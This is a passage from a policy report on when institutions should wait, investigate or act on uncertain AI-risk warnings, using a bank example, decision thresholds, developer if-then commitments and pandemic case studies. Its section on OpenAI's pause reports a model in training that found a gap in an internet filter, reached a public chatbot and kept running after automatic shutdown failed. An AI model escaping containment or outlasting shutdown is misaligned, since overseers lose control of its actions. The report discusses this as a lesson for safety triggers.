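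Google DeepMind's approach varies with the size of the harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) favour "observe and mitigate" for most risks, which means releasing a system in stages, watching for problems and fixing those that occur. For harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, they think developers must act before the evidence is clear, though they concede that early measures are more likely to backfire. They postpone addressing the most speculative risks, such as those from AI far beyond human intelligence, until researchers know more about how the relevant capabilities would arise.

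This is sensible if capabilities arrive gradually enough for people to notice, as Shah and colleagues explicitly assume. Even then, there may be little time to respond. In April 2025 they wrote that models might soon be capable of cyberattacks, and a year later AISI watched a model take over a simulated corporate network. Their approach also lets a company with a commercial interest decide which of its own risks can wait, which is a good argument for the independent assessments that Casper and colleagues want.

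### Where the disagreement lies

Much of this dispute comes from people having different policies in mind. Tokson defends safety requirements for a few large developers, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose limits on AI development and on the open release of models. Someone could consistently support those requirements and oppose those limits. None of these writers objects to incident reports or to stronger defences, and Casper and colleagues agree with their opponents that weak evidence can justify delaying a substantive restriction.

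Even if everyone discussed the same measure, they would still disagree about two things. The first is whether experts' guesses about an unprecedented catastrophe can justify imposing large burdens on people who reject those guesses, which is a question about political authority. The second is whether clear evidence will arrive in time to act on it, and here research on how quickly capabilities appear and spread can help.

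A bank can follow the agencies' five recommendations of June 2026 without taking a side on either question, but a government that restricts a model, as the United States did that month, has to take a side. Even someone who accepts Tokson's argument for precaution would need evidence that the restriction made the worst case less bad.

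## Wait, investigate or act now

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the evidence could change the decision and is likely to arrive before most of the damage occurs. An institution can check both conditions with the figures it used to calculate the break-even probability. Suppose the example bank estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled attack in the coming year.

### What an answer would be worth

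At a 10% chance of attack, buying the general package now has an expected net benefit of $1.5 million (20 × 0.1 − 0.5), while the targeted package costs slightly more than it is expected to save. If the bank could first find out for certain whether the attack will come, nine times out of ten it would learn that no attack is coming and spend nothing. Otherwise it would buy the targeted package, for a net benefit of $25.8 million. On average, choosing with this knowledge is worth $2.58 million, which is $1.08 million more than buying the general package now. This difference, which economists call the value of perfect information, is the most the bank should pay for any study of whether an attack is coming.

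Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a consultant's study gives an alarming answer 70% of the time when an attack is coming and 30% of the time when none is. An alarming answer would raise the bank's estimate from 10% to about 21%, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 4.5%. The general package is the best choice when the estimate is between 2.5% and 28.4%, so the bank would buy it either way and the study would be worth nothing. The study would have to be right at least 78% of the time to change what the bank buys.

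Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) first show that a doctor who has no test should treat if the probability of disease is above h/(b + h), where b is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and h is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For the general package, b is $19.5 million and h is $0.5 million, so the threshold is again 2.5%.

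If a test has some downside and is sometimes wrong, the doctor needs two thresholds instead of this single threshold. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

If the consultant's study costs $50,000, the bank can calculate both thresholds. In millions of dollars, commissioning the study and buying the general package only after an alarming answer is worth:

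0.7 × 19.5p − 0.3 × 0.5(1 − p) − 0.05 = 13.8p − 0.2

Paying for the study first is better than doing nothing when p is above 1.4%, and better than buying the package straight away when p is below 4.8%. A bank that puts its risk at 2%, the bottom of the range from past warnings, should therefore pay for the study. At 10%, it should skip the study and buy the package.

### Keeping options open

Institutions have another reason to wait when a decision is hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the development of wild land, which cannot be reversed if the land later proves more valuable in its natural state. They showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to postpone development, even for someone who cares only about average results. The gain from postponing is called quasi-option value.

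The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that the owner can clear or preserve. Committing to preserve it forever is worth 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it does not. An owner who waits to find out can still get 320 by preserving the forest if it proves valuable, but can get 140 by clearing it if it does not. Waiting is therefore better than committing to preservation, however likely the forest is to prove valuable. Whether waiting is also better than clearing the forest immediately depends on that likelihood.

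For the bank, quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the best purchase it could make today. If the bank could wait without any risk and would then know the answer for certain, quasi-option value would equal the value of perfect information, $1.08 million. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information, so $1.08 million is the maximum.

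If the bank buys early and no attack comes, it wastes $0.5 million on the general package or $3 million on the targeted one. The argument for keeping options open therefore applies mostly to the targeted package.

The value of waiting depends partly on how an institution learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision. A bank hears about attacks on other banks whether or not it acts, but it learns how quickly it can restore its own systems only by building backups and testing them. Where acting produces the information, waiting may teach an institution nothing, and the OECD notes that delay then gains nothing.

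The OECD warns that in climate policy, postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible damage. It also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. The same may be true of the bank, which should check its guess about the general package's everyday savings before refining its theory of when to wait.

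### How long the bank can wait

The bank is unprotected while it waits. If a share f of the year's danger falls within the waiting period, then waiting and choosing with perfect knowledge is worth 2.58 × (1 − f) million dollars. This is more than the $1.5 million value of acting now only if f is below about 42%. If f is higher, the bank should act now.

The 42% limit overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that the bank ends up certain. If what the bank learns is worth only half as much as certainty, the limit falls to 26%. The waiting period also lasts until the protection works, so it includes the months the bank needs to install it.

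To turn the 42% into a date, the bank has to guess how the danger is spread over the year. If it is spread evenly, the limit is five months. But the danger may start low and rise once criminals can download a comparable model and run it without a developer watching. That depends on how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, which can be measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best downloadable model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for two slightly older models at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

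Suppose a closed model shows a new ability today, and all of the year's danger comes after a downloadable model matches it. If matching it takes 6–7 months, the bank reaches the 42% limit about eight and a half to nine months from now, or after about seven months if matching takes only four. If the closed model appeared earlier, the bank must subtract the time since then. For a bank counting from the Five Eyes agencies' June statement, that would be 11 weeks, the time since Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview.

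The bank should treat nine months as an upper limit, because the delay was measured in tests rather than attacks, it has been shrinking, and some attackers already misuse closed models. Criminals may be slow to adopt a new tool, which would give the bank longer, but it should not count on that. It is also hard to think of evidence that could settle within nine months whether this bank will be attacked, so the bank should buy the general package now.

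### Buying the missing numbers

An institution that does need a better estimate can pay people to make one. Conditional forecasts are especially useful for capability warnings because they give the probability of harm if AI passes a specified test. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* collected such forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios for AI's capabilities, and with safeguards in place.

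| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

A government can use these figures in a break-even calculation, comparing the expected deaths the safeguards would prevent with what they would cost. In the influenza scenario, the two safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, preventing at least 850 expected deaths a year.

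Most survey participants thought AI would not match expert virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities and o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. A government that had planned to start preparing when AI matched the virologists would have had no time left to prepare.

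That doesn't mean the risk then rose to 1.5%. When the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median estimate was again 0.3% (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The participants were different, so the comparison is rough. But people may react less strongly to a real breakthrough than to an imagined one, especially once they see how much else an attacker still has to do.

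The second survey accompanied a trial that came closer to measuring the harm itself. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks, some using AI models and the internet and others only the internet. Forecasters expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the median forecast of an outbreak fell to 0.2%. Only about four or five people in each group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. It also used models from mid-2025. The forecasters said in advance that their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

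A bank can copy this method with few resources, but it should ask only about conditions that might change its choice. If its forecasters said that a new open model would raise the risk from 10% to 15%, the bank would still buy the general package, so it doesn't need to ask about that condition.

### Risk models

An institution can build a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of the separate steps, instead of asking for one overall probability. The bank's earlier three-step estimate of 4%, which began with an 80% chance that criminals obtain the capability, was a simple example of this.

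The network's advantage is that new evidence can update every step it is relevant to. Suppose that, if criminals have the capability, there is a 30% chance that some comparable bank will report such an attack within three months. If they don't, there is a 2% chance of a mistaken report. Three months without a report would then lower the probability that criminals have the capability only from 80% to 74%, and the bank's risk from 4% to 3.7%. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety because there would probably be none even if criminals had the capability. A reported attack would raise the probability that they have it to 98%, and should also raise the bank's estimate of how often criminals choose banks.

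*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine networks of this kind, built for the research group SaferAI. Each estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, first without AI and then with AI at various benchmark scores. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of the networks. Following the procedure in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gave a best guess and a range, and the group then discussed the differences and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied figures for the other eight networks.

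In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing their exact numbers will show people where they disagree, but advise against using them for decisions. That advice is sensible, since the simulated experts tended to predict smaller effects than the human experts and were more confident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on best practice, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling.

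### Triggers

An institution that decides to wait should write down what would end the wait. A usable trigger specifies what must be observed, who decides whether it has occurred, what action follows and when the rule lapses. The example bank might write: "If a bank of similar size confirms an AI-run intrusion in the expected form, the head of security has three days to ask the board to fund the targeted package. This rule lapses after 12 months unless the board renews it." Everyone can assume that someone else is watching unless a person is named, and old triggers with no end date pile up until staff ignore them.

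The observation also has to come early enough to act on. AISI's tests suggest that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles at least once every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer that needs five months to install a safeguard should set its trigger at less than half the task length it considers dangerous.

### A decision table for patching

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive of 10 June, applies triggers to software flaws in US federal civilian agencies. Earlier rules had given every known exploited vulnerability (a flaw for which there is evidence of use in real attacks) the same deadline. The new one depends on four questions:

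- Exposure: can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Exploitation: is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Automation: can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Impact: would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

| Answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Exposed, exploited, automatable and total control | Three days, plus a check for signs that attackers have already got in |
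| Some of these | Depends on the combination; 14 days is one of the deadlines, and the longest is 60 |
| None of these | The next scheduled major upgrade |

Nobody has to estimate a probability, because the first three answers stand in for the likelihood of an attack and the fourth for the size of the loss. CISA publishes every answer except exposure for each catalogued flaw, so an agency only has to assess the exposure of its own systems. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, explains that deadlines change with the facts. For example, an agency that disconnects a system from the internet may get longer to fix it.

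The directive is workable largely because it specifies which flaws agencies can fix later. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

Three days is still ambitious. CyberScoop cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, and the median fix took 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace. The agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers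 exploit before CISA lists them.

The gap that Wiley Rein identified is becoming more serious. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has used it, so this trigger always comes too late for the first victims. A bank that borrows the table could set a short deadline for any exposed, automatable flaw without waiting for the listing.

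### Developers' if-then commitments

AI developers have their own triggers, often called if-then commitments. The developer promises to add specific safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

Many of these triggers are hard to measure. In their white paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which let a developer decide afterwards whether a model has crossed the threshold. They found a few measurable criteria, including one from Magic, a developer of coding models, which used a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. An early draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later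 dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Murray and colleagues make the more basic criticism that developers who measure capability but not risk cannot tell whether the promised safeguards are enough.

Anthropic activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required them for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could not rule it out the way it had for earlier models. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and filters aimed at weapons-related requests.

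In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, Anthropic treated without waiting for the test. This was reasonable because the possible harm was enormous, a conclusive test would have taken time, and Anthropic could relax the protections if they proved unnecessary. The main drawbacks were the security work and some blocked requests from legitimate researchers. OpenAI took a similar approach to cyber risk in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that by August 2026 the company was applying its strictest controls to its Astra models because they might reach the next level, "Critical".

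### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026 OpenAI took a more drastic step that it could also reverse. It had already paused some training that summer, after one of its models got into outside systems during a test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI then introduced, which was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. Staff had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to carry on.

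A trigger for action is of little use if nobody has tested the action itself. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

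OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was that its safety case (its written argument that the work was safe) relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, which had proved false. A failed safety assumption is a good trigger for a pause because nobody has to estimate how much harm the model might do. OpenAI said it would end the pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break the system.

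OpenAI was justified in pausing before anyone knew how serious the incident was. The pause delayed its work, but the company could restart that work later, whereas it could not have undone anything a model did on the open internet. However, OpenAI was to judge for itself whether it had met the conditions for resuming, while competing with companies that had not paused.

The same conflict of interest arises when a developer reaches a threshold and then changes it. In August 2026, as its models approached the "Critical" level, OpenAI said its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It tightened its controls at the same time, so this was not simply a retreat, and a rule written before anyone had seen such models may well need correcting. But outsiders can't easily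 tell a correction from an excuse. An institution can make this easier by keeping the old trigger in force until the new one is ready, publishing its reasons for the change, and requiring approval from someone who doesn't benefit from carrying on.

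## Preparing in stages: influenza in 1976 and 2009, COVID-19 in 2020

An institution can respond to a warning in stages, taking the cheap steps immediately and leaving the costly or irreversible ones until the evidence improves. This works only if the early steps don't commit it to the later ones and the later ones can still be taken in time. Governments failed to meet one or the other of these conditions in 1976, 2009 and 2020.

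### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, developed respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) used government files and interviews with the officials involved to reconstruct what the government did next.

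The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies to it. Many specialists also believed that pandemics occurred about once a decade, so another was nearly due. But by March investigators had found infections only at Fort Dix, where 13 men had fallen sick and up to 500 recruits showed evidence of infection. They looked elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other spread from person to person.

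The CDC's expert committee met on 10 March. Most members privately put the probability of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Within days David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. Mathews did not separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. Someone who gave each a 2% chance would have put the probability of both at one in 2,500.

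When Mathews asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown. He reasoned that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that any chance above zero was enough to act on, since no politician could later tell voters that the government had let people die because the odds were low. By that reasoning, any sufficiently frightening warning without a stated probability justifies a full response.

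One committee member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storing it, because a vaccine takes two weeks to protect people and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time.

Only part of the decision was urgent. Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in hens' eggs and had to secure a new supply of eggs within about two weeks. But in his memo, Sencer applied that deadline to the whole programme, including the injections, and described the choice as "go or no go". On 24 March President Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

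Vaccinations began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine harmed people, and reached more than 40 million people in 11 weeks. In that time doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. In November they began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Officials soon estimated the added risk at about one case in 105,000 vaccinations and one death in 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a later estimate of about ten extra cases per million, or roughly 400 among 40 million people.

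### Separating manufacture from use

Neustadt and Fineberg agree that the government could reasonably have started making vaccine at the first hint of a deadly virus, but they think it should have decided separately whether to give it to people. Sencer could have made the injections depend on a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

They also recommend asking experts, before any decision, what evidence would make them change course and what course they would then take. Officials should write down every assumption behind the plan, so that they notice when one fails. The 1976 plan assumed that one dose per person would be enough and that Congress would not need to pass a law on liability. Both assumptions were wrong, but nobody reconsidered the injections as a result. Sencer pointed out that officials had reviewed the programme three times. Neustadt and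 Fineberg replied that the early reviews had nothing to measure the programme against. As long as advisers kept telling Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, he had no reason to change his mind.

Splitting the decision would have saved little money. Vaccine accounted for $100 million of the $134 million that Sencer's memo had estimated, so storing all of it would have saved at most about a quarter of the budget. The main benefits would have been avoiding the cases of paralysis and protecting the CDC's reputation.

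Sencer and a CDC colleague later defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They recall the fear that once the virus appeared elsewhere, it would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. The campaign's pace supports them, since it reached only about a fifth of Americans in 11 weeks. Sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that if swine flu had reappeared, they could have planned and completed a vaccination campaign within two months, because a visible threat would have made everyone cooperate. This is plausible but untested. Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to begin vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate".

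In March the case for planning to vaccinate was stronger than the programme's reputation suggests. At one death per 2 million people vaccinated, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000. If the vaccine could have prevented half that many deaths, vaccination would have prevented more deaths than it caused at any pandemic probability above about 0.4%, well below the 2% at the bottom of the committee's range. But by October eight months had passed without a second outbreak, and the probability may well have fallen below 0.4%. Nobody yet knew the risk of paralysis, which was another reason to hold off until the virus reappeared. The government should have decided afresh in the autumn whether to start the injections, but it had already committed to them in March.

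### H1N1, 2009

In April 2009, laboratories confirmed cases of a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) raised its alert level twice within days and declared a pandemic in June. Britain's chief medical officer warned that as many as 65,000 people in the country could die. The government planned to buy 132 million doses of vaccine, two per person, from GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter.

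According to The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response*, the virus was much milder than officials had feared and killed 457 people in Britain, and the response cost £1.2 billion. Digital Health's *Hine calls for evaluation of flu line* (2010) reported that about £1 billion of that went on drugs and £93 million on a national telephone and online service for people with flu symptoms.

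The government could not easily reduce its order. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the British response, found that neither advance purchase agreement had a break clause, which would have let the government cancel later deliveries. Baxter agreed to one anyway, but GlaxoSmithKline refused to cancel, and more than 30 million doses remained unused, according to BBC News' *Swine flu vaccine contracts 'lacked get out clauses'*. The order had also assumed two doses per person, though one could be enough.

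Hine recommended that future agreements leave the final quantity flexible. This seems right, but suppliers usually charge for flexibility. Commercial confidentiality kept her from publishing how much break clauses would have saved, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government should have paid for them.

Even so, Hine judged the response "proportionate and effective" and the spending justified. A rough calculation supports her. If the response could have prevented half of 65,000 deaths, and preventing each death was worth £1 million, it would have broken even at a 3.7% chance of a pandemic that severe. Officials could reasonably have put the chance higher in the spring of 2009. The calculation justifies preparing for a severe pandemic, but it doesn't justify continuing to take deliveries once the virus had proved mild.

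Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme, chaired the international review of the 2009 response, published as WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). His committee did not assess whether the response was worth its cost. It explained the response partly by public health officials' preference for erring on the side of safety when they face uncertainty and serious harm. It also noted that the threat of H5N1 bird flu had shaped the world's plans. Fineberg wrote that the world had been lucky and remained ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

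WHO's alert phases described how far a virus had spread, and Fineberg's committee criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity. According to Inside Story, two Canadian doctors accused WHO of dropping severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before H1N1 appeared. Whether or not they were right, a government that relied on the phases alone would have responded to a mild virus in the same way as a deadly one. A staged plan therefore needs separate triggers for spread and severity.

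### COVID-19, 2020

WHO's emergency committee advises the director-general on whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which in 2020 was the organisation's highest formal alert. The committee met on 22 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in China, but its members were split. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, after the committee met again.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), reviewed the world's response at the request of WHO's member states. It concluded that WHO should have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, according to Medical Brief. The panel was even more critical of what followed, calling February "a lost month" because many more countries could have acted on the warning, according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*.

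The panel knew how the outbreak had ended, which the committee could not have known. But the panel's criticism of how governments responded in February depends much less on hindsight, because by then they had the formal warning and rising case counts. The lost month was also more than three times as long as the delay in declaring the emergency, and governments that ignored the alarm on 30 January might also have ignored it a week earlier.

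Governments should have begun the first stage of their response in February. They could have expanded testing, ordered protective equipment and planned for more hospital patients without committing to close schools or businesses. If the outbreak had faded, they would have lost some money but kept much of the equipment.

### WHO's "no-regrets" policy and the new alert level

Officials may put off cheap early steps because they fear blame for wasting money. WHO tries to remove that fear with a "no-regrets" policy in its rules for managing emergencies, the *Emergency Response Framework*. WHO accepts that some early spending will prove unnecessary, so the policy isn't limited to no-regret measures, despite its name.

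The policy applies to the first three months of an emergency that WHO has formally graded. During that time, the head of the country office and the manager of the response can approve more spending than usual and draw immediately on regional accounts or a central contingency fund. They still have to document their spending, and WHO expects the manager to return to normal procedures as soon as possible. The time limit is the best part of the design because it stops an emergency power from becoming permanent by default.

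The fund took years to set up. Fineberg's committee recommended one in 2011, but five years after the H1N1 pandemic he knew of no steps towards it, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. The policy also covers only WHO's own spending, so it could not have made governments prepare better in February 2020.

After COVID-19, governments adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on cross-border health threats. The amendments were adopted in 2024 and came into force on 19 September 2025 (Burci, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, 2026). WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. The conditions include a threat of spread across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems (MIA, *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness*, 2025). The declaration encourages countries to take protective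 measures but doesn't compel them.

The new level would have done little to help the divided committee of 22 January, which could only declare an emergency or not. Its members might have agreed more easily on a lower level that called only for cheap preparations, but the amendments added a higher one. The higher level may help if governments decide in advance what they will do when WHO declares it. The United States, which had started the amendment process, formally rejected the amendments, and a few other countries also opted out, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. South Centre (2025) calls the rejection misguided.

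### The three decisions compared

| | Swine flu, 1976 (US) | H1N1, 2009 (UK) | COVID-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | Up to 500 infections at one army base, none found elsewhere | Confirmed spread between countries, severity unclear | Rapid growth in China and cases abroad |
| Easy to reverse | Storing vaccine | An order with a break clause | Extra tests and equipment |
| Hard to reverse | Injecting it | An order without one | The spread of the virus |
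| Main error | Vaccinating against a virus that had disappeared | Buying too much vaccine | Losing a month after the warning |
| Cost of the error | Up to $135 million and about 400 cases of paralysis | An undisclosed part of £1.2 billion | Not known, but probably far larger than the other two |

The error of 2020 probably did the most harm by a wide margin, which supports Sencer and Millar's preference for overreaction. But most of the steps governments failed to take that February would have cost little and been reversible, so the comparison supports starting the first stage early more than it supports starting every stage at once.

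Both overreaction and underreaction damaged trust. A television reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists still admired, and that it had now "lost its innocence". When the government proposed a modest influenza programme two years later, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". But Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the wider public was small. *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found a gap in 2009 between what the US government told people about the H1N1 vaccine and how safe and desirable they thought it was. During the COVID-19 pandemic, leaders who denied the science eroded trust in health measures, according to the Independent Panel (Medical Xpress, 2021).

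### What carries over to AI warnings

A bank can pay separately to prepare a targeted countermeasure and to install it, as the US government could have done with its vaccine. Suppose the example bank has already bought the general package and would still lose $20 million in an AI-enabled attack. Suppose also that the targeted package would avert 72% of that loss, or $14.4 million. At a 10% chance of attack, buying the targeted package outright for $3 million loses the bank about $1.6 million on average.

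Now suppose the supplier offers to design and test the package for $0.3 million and to install it for a further $2.9 million if the bank asks. The bank sets a trigger that gives enough notice of 80% of attacks and misses the rest. The trigger also goes off needlessly in 10% of the years without an attack, so its total chance of going off is 17%. In millions of dollars, the staged purchase is worth:

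0.1 × 0.8 × 14.4 − 0.3 − 0.17 × 2.9 ≈ 0.4

Staging makes a bad purchase slightly worthwhile, even though the package costs more in total. But if the trigger gives enough notice of only 40% of attacks, the bank loses about $0.1 million. The staged purchase breaks even when the trigger gives enough notice of just under half of attacks.

That condition is hard to meet for AI. Influenza has visible symptoms, and laboratories can identify the virus and count its victims. When months of searching found no swine flu outside Fort Dix, the CDC therefore had strong evidence that it was not spreading. An attacker can use an AI capability in secret, so a few months without a detected attack give a bank much weaker evidence that the threat is absent.

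A new virus also usually appears in one place and takes weeks to reach others, while a developer that publishes a model's weights makes it available to attackers everywhere on the same day. A bank should therefore probably tie its trigger to something earlier than an attack, such as the release of a downloadable model that passes a particular test. This would give the bank more notice but also more false alarms, since many capable models will never harm it. The influenza season gives officials a natural date for deciding again, but a bank has to choose its own review dates.

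A bank can undo most of its precautions, unlike an injection, so it can go further on limited evidence than the US government should have gone in 1976. The British contracts are a closer parallel because a security supplier may offer the bank a discount for a multi-year commitment. The bank should work out what a right to cancel is worth before giving it up.

A government can apply the same division to restrictions on AI. It can draft an export control, work out whom it would affect and publish what evidence would bring it into force, without restricting anyone's access to a model. Officials who have prepared a restriction may become keen to use it, as Sencer was with his vaccine, so someone else should decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

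## General protection or targeted countermeasures

So far the example bank has had little reason to buy its targeted package, because the general package recovers most of its cost even in a year without an AI-enabled attack. A no-regret measure recovers all of its cost in such a year. The five actions that the Five Eyes agencies urged in June 2026 sound like no-regret measures, but whether they are depends on costs that the agencies did not discuss.

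### The no-regret test

Climate planners use the idea for drains, dams and houses, which must last for decades in weather nobody can predict in detail. In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte argued that forecasts would not become accurate enough soon, so engineers should make infrastructure robust instead of optimising it for one model's projections. A presentation by Hallegatte (2010) lists five ways to do this, and each has an equivalent for a bank.

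| Strategy | Climate example | A bank's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret measures | Better building standards | Closing the accounts of staff who have left |
| Reversible choices | Strict land-use plans, which officials can relax later | A security contract with a right to cancel |
| Cheap safety margins | Drains in Copenhagen | Spare backup capacity |
| Shorter lifetimes | Shorter-lived houses in hurricane areas | Renting equipment for two years instead of buying it for ten |
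| "Soft" measures | Financial and institutional changes instead of construction | Insurance, or a rehearsed recovery plan |

Only the first kind has to bring benefits "even in absence of climate change", as Hallegatte put it. The others limit regret if the forecast is wrong.

A strict test for a bank is whether the measure would pay for itself if the AI threat never came. The cost has to include staff time, downtime and the work those staff would otherwise have done. This last item is easy to forget. Federal staff, for example, put off other fixes while they dealt with the Log4j flaw. The bank should count only savings from attacks and failures it would face anyway. If the security team raises its estimate of ordinary breaches "because of AI", it will count the threat twice, once in that estimate and again when it estimates the probability of an attack.

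The bank should also test each measure separately, because a good package can hide a poor purchase. Suppose its general package breaks down like this:

| $ million | Cost | Ordinary savings | Loss averted if the attack comes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter access control | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | None needed |
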